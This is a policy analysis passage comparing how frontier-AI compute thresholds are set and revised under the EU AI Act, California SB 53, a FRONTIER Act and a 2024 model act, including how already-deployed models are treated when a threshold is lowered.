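| Rule | Who decides | When | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | When necessary | Up or down |
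| California SB 53 | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Whenever it passes a new law | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A Commerce Department official | Review at least every two years | Up only |
| 2024 model act | The new federal agency | Review every year by 1 September | Mainly towards stricter rules |

The Commission would use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This process is fairly quick, but it depends on the Commission choosing to act.

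In California, the department recommends changes but only the legislature can make them, so even an urgent change would have to wait for a new law. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025) reproduces the section of SB 53 that sets out the review. The department must consult academics, industry and the open-source community before reporting to the legislature. It must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. Taken literally, that would exclude older models as the frontier advanced, even if they were still dangerous. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress passed a threshold that could only rise, California might come under pressure to follow it.

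The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to consider advances in algorithms when it reviews the thresholds. Such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the regulator would have no power to lower one. Mowshowitz noticed the opposite bias in the 2024 model act, which required the agency to check each year whether its thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate, but not whether they were still necessary. He suggested asking both questions, which would improve either text.

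Letting an agency raise thresholds but not lower them would stop it from extending its own reach, and would assure start-ups not covered by the law that only Congress could bring them in. But Congress may take years to act, and the models most likely to slip under a fixed threshold in that time are efficient ones from small firms. A reasonable compromise would let the agency lower the compute threshold by up to a factor of three at each review, but attach only light duties, such as registration and a danger test, to the newly covered models. Congress could keep the power to extend the heavier duties to them.

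### Models already in use when a threshold changes

Raising a threshold causes few problems for existing models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a change takes effect at least 180 days after the regulator publishes the final rule. It applies only to obligations that arise from then on, so a company already required to have an audit would still have to have it.

Lowering a threshold is harder because doing so brings in models that people already use. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, moving a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2028 would bring in about 84 models at once. If the regulator could test four a month, it would need 21 months to test them all.

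The 2024 model act would have avoided this by exempting existing systems. But under a permanent exemption, a developer could keep improving an exempt model instead of training a new one. The EU instead gave providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. That transition period covers the start of the law, so a later change to the threshold would need its own.

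A licensing regime could require all newly covered developers to register within 30 days and let them keep each model in service until the regulator had tested it. The regulator would test the most capable and most widely used models first. A model would lose this temporary permission if its developer gave it substantial new training or wanted to publish its weights. For models whose weights are already public, the duties could apply only to companies that host them and to developers that release new versions.
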